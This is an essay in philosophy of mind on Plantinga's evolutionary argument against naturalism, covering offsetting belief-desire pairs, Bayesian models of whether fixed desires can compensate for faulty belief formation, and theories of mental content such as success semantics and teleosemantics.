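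Fitelson and Sober also argue that even if selection acts only on behaviour, it doesn't follow that true beliefs are no more likely to evolve than false ones. Plantinga quotes the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who wrote that a nervous system's main job is to get the body parts where they should be, and that truth "takes the hindmost". Fitelson and Sober take her to mean that once we know that a set of beliefs produces adaptive behaviour, learning whether it is true doesn't change the probability that it evolves. But if we know only that a barometer reading is low, we should expect rain, even though the reading wouldn't change the probability of rain once we knew that a storm was coming. In the same way, truth may be a good sign that beliefs will produce adaptive behaviour. How good a sign it is depends partly on how often unusual desires accompany false beliefs, which Paul's case doesn't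 establish.

### How much depends on Paul?

Offsetting pairs contribute surprisingly little to Plantinga's later estimate. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, he repeats the story of Paul but then concedes, for the sake of argument, a probability of about 0.9 that faculties are reliable if what creatures believe affects what they do and their beliefs are adaptive. (He adds that this probability may instead be inscrutable.) He gives this common-sense case a probability of 0.3. The remaining 0.7 goes to the possibility that content is causally idle, in which case he puts the probability of reliable faculties at 0.2. The total is

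0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

Plantinga calls the idea of a calculation laughable and means these figures as vague estimates. Still, the low result comes almost entirely from his view that, if beliefs are structures in the brain, only their physical properties cause behaviour. If we ruled out Paul and the witches entirely and replaced 0.9 with 1, the total would rise only to 0.44. If we were certain that the common-sense case held, it would be 0.9.

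Another argument in the same essay is meant to hold even if a belief's content simply is a set of physical properties. The brain state produces the same movements whether the belief is true or false, so Plantinga infers that truth makes no difference to how adaptive the belief is. He therefore gives each belief about a 0.5 probability of being true. If a creature had 1,000 independent beliefs, the probability that at least three-quarters of them were true would then be less than 10⁻⁵⁸.

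In *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, Boudry and Vlerick (2014) reply that this confuses the act with its success. A hominid who believes that a mushroom isn't poisonous will eat it whether or not he is right, but the meal will do him good only if he is right. This seems a good answer if the hominid wants to live, but one who wanted to poison himself would eat the mushrooms he thought poisonous, and would survive only when he was wrong. So Boudry and Vlerick show that truth matters to fitness if desires are ordinary, but Paul's desires need not be ordinary. They refer readers to Fales for such cases.

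Boudry and Vlerick also attack Plantinga's remark that an organism can flee predators and find mates without having true beliefs, or any beliefs at all. Bacteria manage without beliefs, but it doesn't follow that a creature which already guides its actions by beliefs can manage with false ones. Similarly, most organisms live without wings, yet most birds depend on them because their ancestors took to flight. Boudry and Vlerick call this adaptive path dependency. It refutes the comparison with simpler organisms, but it doesn't affect the case of Paul, who already guides his actions by beliefs.

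### Reliable about what?

R treats reliability as a single property of all our faculties. Fitelson and Sober propose listing how reliable we are on each subject instead. They would expect evolution to make us good at forming beliefs about practical matters that affect survival and reproduction, and worse at philosophy, theology and theoretical science. Psychologists have found systematic errors in human reasoning, which suggests that our reliability does vary. Plantinga accepts the division by subject, and jokes that only the occasional assistant professor of logic needs to prove Gödel's theorems to survive and reproduce.

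Splitting R up also changes what a low probability would mean, because a good theory can make a long list of truths improbable. If a theory gives each of 100 independent items on the list a probability of 0.99, it gives the whole list a probability of only about 0.37.

In the 1993 book, Plantinga also gives a preliminary argument that N and E are probably not both true, given that R is true. Fitelson and Sober find that the probabilities he uses contradict each other. Plantinga sets P(R) close to 1, but he also holds that R is improbable given N and E and probable given traditional theism. He treats these as the only two significant alternatives and gives them comparable probabilities before taking R into account. If each has a probability of about one half, P(R) must be roughly the average of a low number and a high one. If those numbers are 0.2 and 1, for example, P(R) is about 0.6 rather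 than close to 1. Plantinga could avoid this contradiction by assuming from the start that theism is almost certain, but he would then be assuming most of what the argument is meant to prove.

Plantinga (2003) admits in *Probability and defeaters* that in his preliminary argument he confused the probability of R by itself with the probability of R given our background knowledge. He maintains that his main argument is unaffected.

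### The step to self-defeat

Plantinga's main argument is that someone who accepts N and E, and sees that P(R|N&E) is low or inscrutable, has a "defeater" for R, which is a reason to stop believing it. He compares this to having a thermometer from a factory whose owner hates technology and deliberately makes at least some of the instruments unreliable. If you couldn't tell how likely yours was to work, and had no other information about the temperature, you shouldn't believe its reading. All our beliefs come from our cognitive faculties, so a reason to doubt those faculties is a reason to doubt every belief, including the belief in N and E. Testing the faculties would not help, because we would have to use them to run the test and understand the result. Plantinga concludes that nobody who follows the argument can rationally accept N and E together, which is different from concluding that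 they are false.

Fitelson and Sober object that people who accept N and E may have other grounds for R, and that giving up R would not require giving up every belief. A reason to doubt that at least 90 per cent of our beliefs are true need not be a reason to doubt that at least half are. Boudry and Vlerick add that the theory of evolution also depends on instruments, mathematics and evidence that many people have gathered and checked over generations, and that confidence can grow gradually as independent results support one another. Plantinga answers that every such check relies on the faculties in doubt. Fitelson and Sober agree that nobody can justify those faculties without relying on them, but say the same is true of a theist who trusts her reasoning because she believes God designed it.

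## Can fixed desires make up for a faulty way of forming beliefs?

Paul needs only one false belief and one unusual desire to escape one tiger. Over a lifetime, though, his eyes, memory and reasoning will produce many thousands of beliefs, while his basic desires will stay much the same. If his way of forming beliefs is faulty, those same desires have to make up for all its errors. The philosopher Stephen Law thinks that for most faulty ways of forming beliefs, no set of desires could do this.

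In *Plantinga's Belief-Cum-Desire Argument Refuted*, Law (2009) accepts that evolution selects for behaviour, and that many combinations of false belief and desire could produce any given adaptive act. He denies that it follows that unreliable belief-forming mechanisms are likely. In an earlier draft, Law said that Plantinga's critics had usually conceded this part of the argument and attacked others.

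### Faulty reasoning

Law begins with the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which infers P from "if P then Q" and Q. Suppose the members of a species commit it by nature. One of them believes that if jumping out of planes is unsafe, so is jumping out of balloons. She knows that jumping out of balloons is unsafe, and concludes that jumping out of planes is too. Another believes that if jumping out of planes is safe, so is jumping with a parachute. She knows that jumping with a parachute is safe, and concludes that jumping out of planes is too. Both start from true premises, but only the first reaches a true conclusion. A desire to die would keep the second one in the plane, because she thinks the jump wouldn't kill her, but it would make the first one jump.

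Perhaps the trouble is that this fallacy sometimes leads to the truth. Law therefore considers counter-induction, in which a person predicts the opposite of what he has observed and so is nearly always wrong. A counter-inductor sees that others live when they eat and die when they stop, and he concludes that eating will kill him. If he wants to die, he eats, so in this case his desire makes up for his faulty reasoning. But he also sees that people get food only if they forage, and he concludes that foraging will leave him without food. He wants food because he thinks eating it will kill him, so he stays at home and starves.

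Each inverted belief about means reverses what he does, and so does an inverted desire. If n inverted beliefs link an act to the outcome, the desire to die brings the number of reversals to n + 1, so he does the right thing only when n is odd. Suppose, as a third step, that he needs a basket to forage and believes that picking one up will prevent him from foraging.

| Act | Inverted beliefs between act and survival | If he wants to live | If he wants to die |
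|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 1 | Refuses | Eats |
| Foraging | 2 | Forages | Refuses |
| Picking up a basket | 3 | Refuses | Picks it up |

To stay alive, the counter-inductor must pick up his basket, forage and eat what he finds, but neither wanting to die nor wanting to live leads him to do all three. If he wants to die, he picks up the basket but then won't forage. If he wants to live, he won't pick up the basket, and although he would forage if he could do it without one, he wouldn't eat what he found.

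Law concludes that no set of desires could make such reasoning adaptive. This is slightly too strong, because the counter-inductor might want to die but also love foraging for its own sake, and so forage regardless of what he thought it led to. But he would need another such desire for every second step in every chain, and his beliefs about those steps would no longer guide him. Law's other point is therefore more important. Reasoning is useful largely because it lets a creature deal with situations its ancestors never met, and evolution can't supply in advance the desires that would make each new false conclusion harmless. For example, if someone invents the fishing net, a love of foraging with baskets won't make the counter-inductor use it.

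### Memory and perception

Law's example of bad memory works in a similar way. A hominid correctly believes that she will live if she eats and die if she doesn't, but later misremembers both beliefs as their opposites. A desire to die would now lead her to eat. But if her desires are fixed, she also wanted to die when she still remembered correctly, so she would already have stopped eating. To keep eating throughout, she would have to start wanting to die just when her memory failed.

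Whether a fixed desire can make up for faulty perception depends largely on whether the errors follow a pattern. If a tiger looks like a rabbit one time, a chair the next and a side of beef the time after that, no fixed desire will reliably make an animal run from it. But if tigers always look like rabbits, a strong desire to run from rabbits is enough.

Law doubts that this solution extends to complicated behaviour. He imagines a team that has to fetch food from the end of a narrow ledge, past a poisonous snake. One of them might believe that a little man at the end of a white line will give him a "tickle stick" if he walks carefully along the line and jumps after 15 seconds. If he also wants to be tickled, and thinks that eating the stick is the best way to be tickled, he might get the food. But on another day the food may lie across a chasm that the team has to bridge with a tree trunk,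 and he would fall over the edge if he acted on the same belief and desire.

The example shows that an invented story which suits one route won't suit the next, but not that every systematic error would fail. A perceptual system might misrepresent chasms as consistently as it misrepresents ledges. Law also considers a creature that sees shapes correctly but is systematically wrong about positions. He says he tried and failed to imagine a visual mechanism like this producing successful teamwork, and he asks anyone who thinks there are many to describe some. If one evolved, he adds, accurate vision would most likely come first, followed by a device that reassigned positions and new desires that cancelled its effects. This second stage would bring no benefit, because behaviour was already adaptive. Even if the second stage did occur, a creature with a good memory and sound reasoning might discover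 that it was seeing positions wrongly and correct for the error.

These considerations are reasonable, but Law's failure to imagine a mechanism is weak evidence that there isn't one. For an agent that maximises expected utility, we can calculate which faults in forming beliefs a fixed set of desires could make up for.

### A wrong starting point

Suppose an animal forms its beliefs by Bayes's rule. It begins with a prior P(s) for each state of the world s, the probability it gives to s before looking or listening. It then receives some evidence e, which has a likelihood L(e|s), the probability of that evidence if s holds. By Bayes's rule, the new probability of s is proportional to P(s) × L(e|s). So the animal should choose the act a for which the sum over all states of

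P(s) × L(e|s) × U(a,s)

is highest. (To get the exact expected utility, we would divide by the overall probability of the evidence, but this is the same for every act.)

Now suppose another animal uses the wrong prior P′(s) and the wrong likelihood L′(e|s). It will make the same choices if we multiply each of its utilities U(a,s) by

[P(s) ÷ P′(s)] × [L(e|s) ÷ L′(e|s)]

because the errors then cancel. If only the prior is wrong, the second bracket equals 1 and the factor is P(s) ÷ P′(s). This does not mention the evidence, so an animal could be born with the altered utilities and choose correctly whatever it went on to see or hear. The one exception is a state to which the animal gives a prior of 0 although it can occur. No utility, however large, makes up for a probability of 0.

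Suppose a predator is at a waterhole on one visit in twenty. The animal hears a rustle with probability 0.8 if the predator is there and 0.1 if it isn't. As before, fleeing always has a utility of −1, and staying has a utility of −50 if the predator is there and 0 otherwise.

| Accurate animal | Chance of a predator | Fleeing | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a rustle | 0.296 | −1 | −14.8 |
| After silence | 0.012 | −1 | −0.58 |

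The accurate animal flees after a rustle and stays after silence. The complacent animal starts from a prior of 0.005 instead of 0.05, but its utilities are ten times the accurate animal's if a predator is there and 0.955 times if none is. After a rustle, it puts the chance of a predator at 0.039, and its expected utilities are −1.30 for fleeing and −19.3 for staying. Both are 1.30 times the accurate animal's, so it flees too. After silence, both are 0.965 times the accurate animal's, so it stays. Rescaling utilities could already make up for a wrong belief in a single choice, and here the same rescaled utilities make up for the wrong prior after either signal.

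### Misread evidence

If the likelihoods are wrong, the factor contains L(e|s) ÷ L′(e|s), which generally changes with the evidence. Suppose an animal treats a rustle as the accurate animal treats silence, and vice versa. With ordinary desires, it stays when it hears a rustle and flees when it doesn't. If it survived 1,000 visits, it would lose 2,865, compared with 635 for the accurate animal and 1,000 for a deaf one that always fled.

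A real rustle is eight times as likely with a predator there as without one (0.8 ÷ 0.1), but the misreading animal treats it as only two-ninths as likely (0.2 ÷ 0.9). To make up for this, its utilities when a predator is there would have to be multiplied by 36, relative to its utilities when there isn't one. After silence it makes the opposite mistake, so the factor would have to be 1/36, and no single fixed factor can correct both mistakes.

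Fixed desires can make up for some misreadings more easily. Suppose an animal thinks rustles are more common than they are, and gives them a probability of 32/35 when a predator is there and 8/35 when one isn't. It then takes a rustle to be four times as likely with a predator there as without one, when the correct ratio is eight, and silence to be one-ninth as likely, when the correct ratio is two-ninths. Both ratios are half what they should be, just as if the animal had started with too low a prior probability of a predator. Doubling the utilities it assigns to outcomes with a predator there makes up for both errors.

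Utilities can also change in ways other than being multiplied by a positive number. Suppose that the animal that confuses rustles with silence also has all its desires reversed, so that fleeing is worth 1 to it, staying with a predator there is worth 50 and staying without one is worth 0. After a rustle it puts the chance of a predator at 0.012, values staying at 0.58 and flees. After silence it puts the chance at 0.296, values staying at 14.8 and stays. Both choices are correct. This matches the first version of the Paul example, in which he wants a tiger to eat him but runs because he thinks that this one probably won't.

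Fixed desires can make up for the animal's faulty way of forming beliefs because it only ever has two beliefs to act on. Each act has two utilities, one if a predator is there and one if not, and we can choose them to give the act any expected utility we like under each belief. With more signals, the animal has more beliefs to act on but still only two utilities per act to adjust.

Suppose it also has a sense of smell that works properly. It catches a scent with probability 0.5 if a predator is there and 0.05 if not, independently of what it hears.

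| Evidence | True chance of a predator | Right act | Misreading animal's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rustle and scent | 0.81 | Flee | 0.10 |
| Silence and scent | 0.10 | Flee | 0.81 |
| Rustle, no scent | 0.18 | Flee | 0.006 |
| Silence, no scent | 0.006 | Stay | 0.18 |

With its desires reversed, the animal stays when it both hears and smells the predator. No other fixed desires would make it choose correctly every time either, because it would have to flee when its estimate is 0.10, stay when it is 0.18 and flee when it is 0.81. The expected utility of each act changes in a straight line as the estimate rises, and two different straight lines cross at most once. So fleeing can't be better than staying at 0.10 and 0.81 but worse at 0.18.

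Fixed desires could make up for the errors of an animal that misread scent as well as sound. Its estimates of the chance of a predator would be 0.006, 0.18 and 0.10 in the first three rows and 0.81 in the last. If it valued fleeing at 1, and staying at 2 with a predator there and 0 without one, it would flee whenever its estimate was below one half, which is right in every row. So offsetting desires fail for the animal that misreads only sound because it reads scent correctly.

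### One bias, many desires

Participants in a discussion under the Overcoming Bias blog post *Bias, not a bug* approached the same question through research on courtship. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, had proposed that evolution biases judgements when one kind of mistake has been more harmful than the other, and used this to explain why men overestimate women's sexual interest in them. A participant called Carl compared two ways to make a carbon monoxide alarm more sensitive. One is to damage the sensor so that it misreads the gas, and the other is to keep the sensor accurate and lower the level at which the bell rings. Robin, another participant, found it puzzling that evolution had apparently built some of our preferences into biased probability estimates when it could have changed our desires.

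Curt thought the two were equivalent because of the rescaling described earlier. Suppose a piece of evidence, true or misleading, multiplies someone's degree of belief in each world x by E(x). Curt is right that dividing the utilities by E can cancel a bias for any single E that is never zero. But the animal that confuses rustles with silence has one E after a rustle and a different E after silence, and fixed utilities can't correct for both.

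Nick replied that offsetting preferences might always exist in theory but would often be extremely complicated. He imagined Alice, who lives on a line running from Zero to One and moves towards whichever end she thinks is nearer. Bob gets the same clues but is biased towards thinking he is near Zero. If he prefers being near One to being near Zero by the right amount, he will behave as Alice does. But if Bob's error is instead to give too much weight to his latest clue, his preferences would have to vary over time and depend on which clues he had received for him to behave as she does.

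Nick's two versions of Bob closely match the cases of a wrong prior and a misread likelihood. Suppose an animal at the waterhole listens twice and counts the second sound twice. To make up for this, its dread of predators would have to be 4.5 times as strong if the second sound was silence, and an eighth as strong if it was a rustle.

In Nick's other example, a woman believes that "all men are pigs". On a date, this might make her behave like someone who judges men accurately but strongly wants to avoid being taken advantage of. But when a friend asks how the date went, she says it went badly, and over time the friend notices that she always underestimates her dates. To prevent this, she would also need an obsessive desire not to seem to misread men, strong enough to make her report a success she doesn't believe in. Nick expected each new context to require another such desire. He compared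 these desires to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers added to keep a failing model in line with the planets. He thought some of the necessary desires would probably be missing, so the bias would still affect behaviour.

This is a problem even if the woman's only mistake is an overly pessimistic prior. The factor P(s) ÷ P′(s) restores her choices only if it multiplies the utility of every act in state s, including what she says to her friend. A changed attitude to dating alters only some of those utilities.

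Robin doubted that complexity could explain why evolution would bias beliefs. He thought the decision system was equally complex overall whether the complexity lay in the beliefs or in the desires. Nick answered that two processes can turn the same inputs into the same outputs and still differ in complexity, as a Rube Goldberg machine differs from a simple device that does the same job. He thought the normal design would be accurate beliefs with fairly simple desires, and that any departure from it would need a special explanation.

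The waterhole example mostly supports Nick. An accurate animal with two acts and two states needs four utilities. One that confuses rustles with silence needs eight, because the right utilities depend on what it has just heard, and each further sense that it misreads doubles the number. Robin could reply that a simple rule for adjusting the animal's desires to the sounds would replace the long list. But the rule would have to make the animal dread predators more after a rustle and less after silence, in the right proportions. The animal would therefore still need accurate information about rustles, but would hold it in its desires instead of its beliefs.

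Curt also suggested that the brain might track only the product of probability and utility, in which case there would be no separate belief to bias. Another participant objected that people talk about chances and values separately, so the brain can't be tracking only their product.

The equivalence also covers only the effects that beliefs have through choices. One participant pointed out that a man who sincerely believes a woman wants him seems more confident, which may attract her, whereas wanting her more would not have that effect. In a follow-up post, *Biased Courtship*, Robin suggested that biased beliefs help people hide low motives, since a man who pursued women while admitting he had little chance would seem selfish and desperate. Nick replied that hiding one's motives might instead be a reason to underestimate one's own attractiveness. None of them tested these explanations, but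 if a belief also affects a person's manner, changing their desires to restore their choices may not restore the rest of their behaviour.

### The errors that remain

Fixed desires can completely offset a wrong prior, but this gives Plantinga only limited support, because the animal still learns from evidence correctly. Suppose the complacent animal hears five rustles while a predator is there, and each is independent evidence. The accurate animal now puts the chance of a predator at 0.999, and the complacent one at 0.994. Its unusual utilities do no harm, because once it is nearly certain of a predator, multiplying the utility of every act in that state by ten doesn't change which act is best. So it will be badly mistaken mainly where it has little evidence.

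The other error that fixed desires can offset is a complete relabelling, which swaps what every belief and every desire is about. Suppose an animal at the waterhole has "predator" and "no predator" swapped throughout. It starts out 95 per cent sure that a predator is there. It expects a rustle with probability 0.8 from empty grass and 0.1 from a predator, and it dreads staying when there is no predator. After a rustle, it puts the chance that there is no predator at 0.296, gives staying a value of −14.8 and flees. Every number in the calculation matches the accurate animal's, so the two would still behave alike if they gained new senses or options, provided that the swap covers those too.

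Law's case of tigers that look like rabbits would be a relabelling if rabbits also looked like tigers and the animal wanted from each what we would expect it to want from the other. His objections to systematic misperception don't rule this out. He also says he has not refuted another of Plantinga's examples, a creature that believes everything is conscious and builds this into all its beliefs, so that they are false but still guide it well. Like the belief in witches, this adds the same mistake to every belief and needs no unusual desires. But in all these cases, one can ask whether the beliefs are false or we have misidentified what they are about.

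Finally, when an animal has few possible acts, some of its mistaken beliefs don't affect its choices, so its desires don't have to offset them. An animal that can only flee or stay only needs to know whether the chance of a predator is above 0.02. For the animal that counts its second sound twice, the estimate falls on the correct side of 0.02 after every possible pair of sounds, though only barely after a rustle followed by silence. It therefore chooses correctly with ordinary utilities. But suppose it can also graze at the mouth of a burrow, where it loses 1 if a predator is there, or move to a poorer patch, where it always loses 0.3. After silence followed by a rustle, the true chance of a predator is 0.086, so the burrow is better, but the animal puts the chance at 0.43 and moves to the patch.

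## Would beliefs that always led to fitting behaviour still be false?

One of Stephen Law's imaginary animals sees every tiger as a rabbit, and survives because it has a strong desire to run from rabbits. On this description, it has a false belief whenever it meets a tiger. But suppose the animal has a brain state that tigers cause and that always makes it run. Nothing about the state itself shows that it represents rabbits. We could equally say that the animal believes a tiger is near and wants to get away. Whether the belief is false depends on whether it is about rabbits or tigers, and so on what gives a belief its content.

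Perhaps a belief is about whatever causes it. Tigers cause this belief, so it would be about tigers, and it would be true. But a striped blanket might cause it too. The belief would then be about tigers or blankets, and would still be true when the animal ran from a blanket. This is called the disjunction problem. A theory of content has to allow for error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a state can be the belief that today is sunny only if it is false on days that are not sunny. Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, adds that desires raise the same problem, because acting on a desire has unintended results as well as the desired one.

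### Content from success

In his half of Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927), Frank Ramsey describes a chicken that stopped eating a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. We might say the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, meaning only that avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous. Likewise, running is useful to Law's animal only if something dangerous is there, since otherwise running wastes energy. So the animal's belief is about danger, and is true when a tiger causes it and false when a blanket does.

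Ramsey offered this only for simple beliefs, and set aside those that people express in words. J. T. Whyte extended it to all beliefs in 1990, and the resulting theory is called success semantics. According to the theory, as Nanay describes it in *Success semantics* (2012), a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the acts it causes will fulfil the desires that motivate them.

We can apply this definition only if we know what the animal wants. If it wants to avoid tigers without running needlessly, running fulfils its desires only when there is a tiger. If those desires are about rabbits instead, running fulfils them only when there is a rabbit, so its belief is about rabbits after all. Considering more of its desires won't settle which the belief is about if we swap tigers for rabbits in all of them.

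Whyte therefore needed some desires whose content doesn't depend on beliefs. He proposed that a basic desire is for whatever makes it go away and strengthens the behaviour that led to it. Thirst goes away when an animal drinks, and the animal then tends to return to the same stream. We can't relabel its thirst as a desire for sand, because sand doesn't quench it. What an animal fears is harder to identify, because its fear may subside once it has run, whether it ran from a tiger or from the wind. Whyte recognised a similar difficulty with a woman who wants real cherries but can't tell them from imitations, which would end her desire just as well.

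The first of two further objections Nanay discusses is that a man who correctly believes that the cookies are in the cupboard may still fail to get them because he is wrong about where the cupboard is. Defenders of the theory reply that the same belief combines with other beliefs in other acts, so we can work out their contents together, as we solve simultaneous equations. The second objection is that he may fail even if all his beliefs are true, because the cupboard is locked. Whyte answered that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way. Nanay replies that people often act without any such belief, and that if we define it as whatever else must be true for the act to succeed, the theory becomes empty. He keeps success semantics only for the simple representations that guide movement directly. González de Prado Salas (2018) argues in *Still Unsuccessful* that the theory's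 problems remain unsolved.

Degrees of belief also cause trouble. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) gives the example of Ida, who is only half sure that p. She might accept a bet that pays $500 if p is false and costs nothing otherwise. Her act pays off only if p is false, but her belief is still a belief that p. Similarly, an animal that thinks a predator is very unlikely will stay where it is, and staying succeeds only if there is no predator.

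### Content from selection

Teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and others developed from 1984, explains content by biological function. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) illustrates it with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and respond by running into trees, looking up and looking down respectively. Following Millikan, he distinguishes a signal's producer, here the monkey that calls, from its consumer, the monkey that responds. The consumer's response determines the content. Looking up is the right response to an eagle, so the call means "eagle" even if clouds and aeroplanes often prompt it. Within one animal, the visual system can be the producer and the system that controls movement can be the consumer.

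On this view, Law's animal believes that a tiger is near. Its ancestors benefited from running when in this state because tigers were sometimes there, and running from rabbits would have gained them nothing. The theory can also fix the content of desires. In his 1993 book, Papineau says that a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour it. A belief's truth condition is then the condition in which the acts it prompts will satisfy desires. Relabelling every belief and desire changes neither behaviour nor the history of selection. An aversion that spread because it kept animals away from predators is still an aversion to predators under any other label.

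Teleosemantics rules out a species that inherits Paul's desire to be eaten by tigers but always runs from them. A desire could not have spread by getting its owners eaten, and if it spread by making them run, teleosemantics would not count it as a desire to be eaten. But one man could still resemble Paul. He might want to pet cats, as many people do, and mistake a tiger for a big friendly cat, since these ideas could have acquired their contents on other occasions.

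The tribe that believes in witches is a harder case. Calling a tiger a tiger-witch never changes what the tribe's members do, so selection does not favour the part about witches. Ramsey's formula also leaves that part out, because running from the tiger is useful even though witches don't exist. Their belief would then be only that a tiger is near, and it would be true. This seems right for a tribe that only eats, hunts and runs. But if its members also tell one another how witches came to exist, it is hard to deny that they have false beliefs about witches. A theory that left out everything that makes no difference to survival would also leave out many ordinary beliefs about the distant past.

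### Useful but false

Papineau holds that a useful belief can be false even if truth is a matter of biological function. Suppose most of the monkeys' eagle calls are false alarms. The habit of calling, like an animal's habit of taking every rustle for a predator, is useful only because the danger is occasionally real. The call's function is therefore to get monkeys to look up when there is an eagle, although it rarely achieves this.

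A false belief can also lead to success by luck. A thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up, and finds a pool on the way. It gets its water, but its belief that there is water in the stream has not fulfilled its function, which was to direct the monkey to water there.

Some beliefs may be useful because they are false. Papineau imagines Cuthbert Coward, who would rather stay unhurt than win a battle. Natural selection may have disposed people like him to believe that they won't be injured, so that they fight and win something of biological value. If Cuthbert fights and is wounded, the belief has helped make him fight but frustrated his desire to stay unhurt. Papineau says that a belief's normal purpose is to help satisfy desires, which requires it to be true. This belief also has a special purpose, to make Cuthbert fight, which it can serve even when false. In Papineau's view,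 only the normal purpose fixes the belief's content. Without this distinction, the belief that he won't be injured might count as true even when he is injured.

So teleosemantics does not by itself make beliefs mostly true. *Naturalistic Representation* (1991) quotes a stronger condition from Papineau, that a type of belief must "have had a history of usually being true". This would guarantee that most beliefs of each type were true in the past, but the monkey example suggests it is too strong. A state can be about eagles even if an eagle was rarely there, because the few occasions when one was there mattered so much.

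### Content from charity

Davidson's principle of charity offers another account of content. He held that we should interpret someone, as far as we can, as "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by our own standards. David Lewis thought that among the pairs of beliefs and desires that fit a person's behaviour, we should prefer those that would be reasonable for someone who had lived that person's life. Both philosophers took charity to be part of what makes an interpretation correct, as well as a useful method of guessing.

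The principle of charity clearly supports interpreting the animal's state as being about tigers rather than rabbits. If the state is about rabbits, the animal is wrong whenever it meets a tiger, and its dread of rabbits is pointless. If the state is about tigers, the animal is right and its fear is sensible. Charity would also lead us to interpret the complacent animal's estimate of one in 200 as an accurate estimate of one in 20, provided that nothing inside the animal was evidence against this.

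The principle of charity rules out interpreting Paul as wanting to be eaten if all we know is that he ran from a tiger. But if he often told his friends how much he wanted a tiger to eat him, and went looking for hungrier ones, the best overall interpretation might include this odd desire. Similarly, an interpreter might translate the tribe's word for "witch" as "thing", unless its members also described spells and covens.

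### If content causes nothing

Plantinga could accept that behaviour is evidence of content and still ask why content should affect selection. He thinks that if beliefs are structures in the brain, their content has no causal effect, a view called semantic epiphenomenalism. The same structure would produce the same movement with different content or none, so selection could not favour true beliefs for what they represent.

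In *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*, a blog post containing his 2012 *Analysis* paper, Law replies that selection could still favour true beliefs. He assumes only that a state's effects on behaviour help determine what content it is likely to have.

Law gives the example of an invented content that a state has if it scores at least 30 points. The state gets 20 points for causing one kind of behaviour, 20 for causing another and 15 for a property unrelated to behaviour, and loses 12 for causing a third kind of behaviour. No single property is essential, and the unrelated one could be something that no theory based on behaviour could capture. But if the first two kinds of behaviour help a creature survive and the third harms it, selection will tend to favour states with this content, even though the content itself causes nothing.

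He then imagines a man who badly wants water and whose only reachable water is five miles south. If a brain state, together with this desire, typically makes people walk five miles south, it is probably the belief that there is water there. If the man has that state, his belief is true and he lives, but if he has a state that sends people north, he probably believes that there is water to the north, and he dies. By favouring the state that sends him south, selection also favours the true belief.

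Law's reply to the argument from idle content is a good one. Plantinga imagines keeping a brain structure and all its effects while changing what it represents, and Law denies that we can do this freely. But Law's example assumes that the man wants water. Suppose we replace water with sand in both the man's desire and his belief. He now wants sand, falsely believes that there is sand to the south, and still walks south. This fits Law's link between belief and behaviour equally well, because a state that makes someone who wants sand walk south is probably the belief that there is sand to the south.

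Law anticipated a question about odd desires in a 2010 draft, Skeptic Ink's *Latest version EAAN paper*, and answered it with his argument about fixed desires. That argument deals with bad reasoning and bad memory but not with a consistent relabelling. To rule out the man who wants sand, Law also needs a link between a desire and what satisfies it. The man drinks when he reaches the water and then stops looking, which is strong evidence that he wanted water. Whyte's basic desires, Papineau's history of selection and Lewis's version of charity would each provide such a link.

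Law admits he has not proved that these links exist. He thinks many people find them intuitively obvious, including people who reject materialism, and that Plantinga would have to show that the links are unlikely if naturalism is true.

### Does truth still explain success?

If a belief's truth condition is whatever makes acts based on it succeed, it seems empty to add that true beliefs lead to success. In the terms of *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth*, such a theory explains truth by success rather than the other way round. This is like defining a door's key as whatever opens the door, then saying that the key opened the door because it was the door's key.

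The objection is fair against anyone who offers the definition as the reason why true beliefs are useful. But we can still explain why a particular key opened a particular door by describing the key's shape and the lock. Similarly, we can explain that the animal survived because there was a tiger and it ran. According to the theory, the tiger's presence makes the belief true, but whether a tiger is present is a fact independent of the theory. Teleosemantics also fixes content by what helped an animal's ancestors, so whether true beliefs help the animal now is a further question. If tigers died out, for example, the animal might be better off without its fear of them.

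The definition also doesn't settle how often the animal is right. On all these theories, an animal that takes every rustle for a predator may have a state that is about predators and still be wrong 95 times in 100. So the theories give good reason to reject examples of creatures whose beliefs are false only because we have relabelled them, but they leave open whether selection produces reliable ways of forming beliefs.

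### When evidence favours attributing errors

We could avoid attributing errors by making the contents of beliefs broader. If a frog snaps at flies and sometimes at small metal pellets, we could say it believes "fly or pellet" and is never wrong. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, show that such safe beliefs can be worse for the frog. Suppose a fly is present a quarter of the time and a pellet half the time, and the frog gains 1 by eating a fly and loses 2 by eating a pellet. A frog that believes only "fly or pellet", and eats both, averages 0.25 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.75. A frog that eats only what it takes to be a fly, and mistakes each for the other one time in ten, averages 0.25 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.125. It has more false beliefs but does better, because it can treat flies and pellets differently.

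Roche and Sober then ask how a scientist could tell which belief a frog has. They assume, for the sake of the exercise, that a brain state means whatever makes it more likely to occur when other causes are held fixed. They compare hypotheses about these causes by the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict new data. To calculate it, one adjusts the model's free parameters to fit the data as well as possible, takes the natural logarithm of the probability of the data under the fitted model, and subtracts the number of free parameters. The subtraction matters because a model with enough parameters can fit chance variation in the data. A curve with 15 parameters can pass exactly through 15 points, but a straight line that allows for error may predict the next point better.

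Suppose a researcher shows a frog 400 scenes, 100 of each of four kinds. The brain state occurs in 90 of the scenes with both a fly and a pellet, 90 with only a fly, 15 with only a pellet and 10 with neither.

| What the state means | Log-probability of the data | Free parameters | Score | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | −140.4 | 1 | −141.4 | 25 |
| Fly or pellet, with no difference between them | −226.7 | 1 | −227.7 | 10 |
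| Fly or pellet, with separate effects | −139.8 | 3 | −142.8 | 10 |

(All three models also need a rate at which the state occurs when nothing is there. Counting this rate as a parameter would lower every score by 1.) The model on which the frog makes the most mistakes scores best. The most complex model fits the data slightly better, but not by enough to justify its extra parameters. With other data, the model with the broader content could score best.

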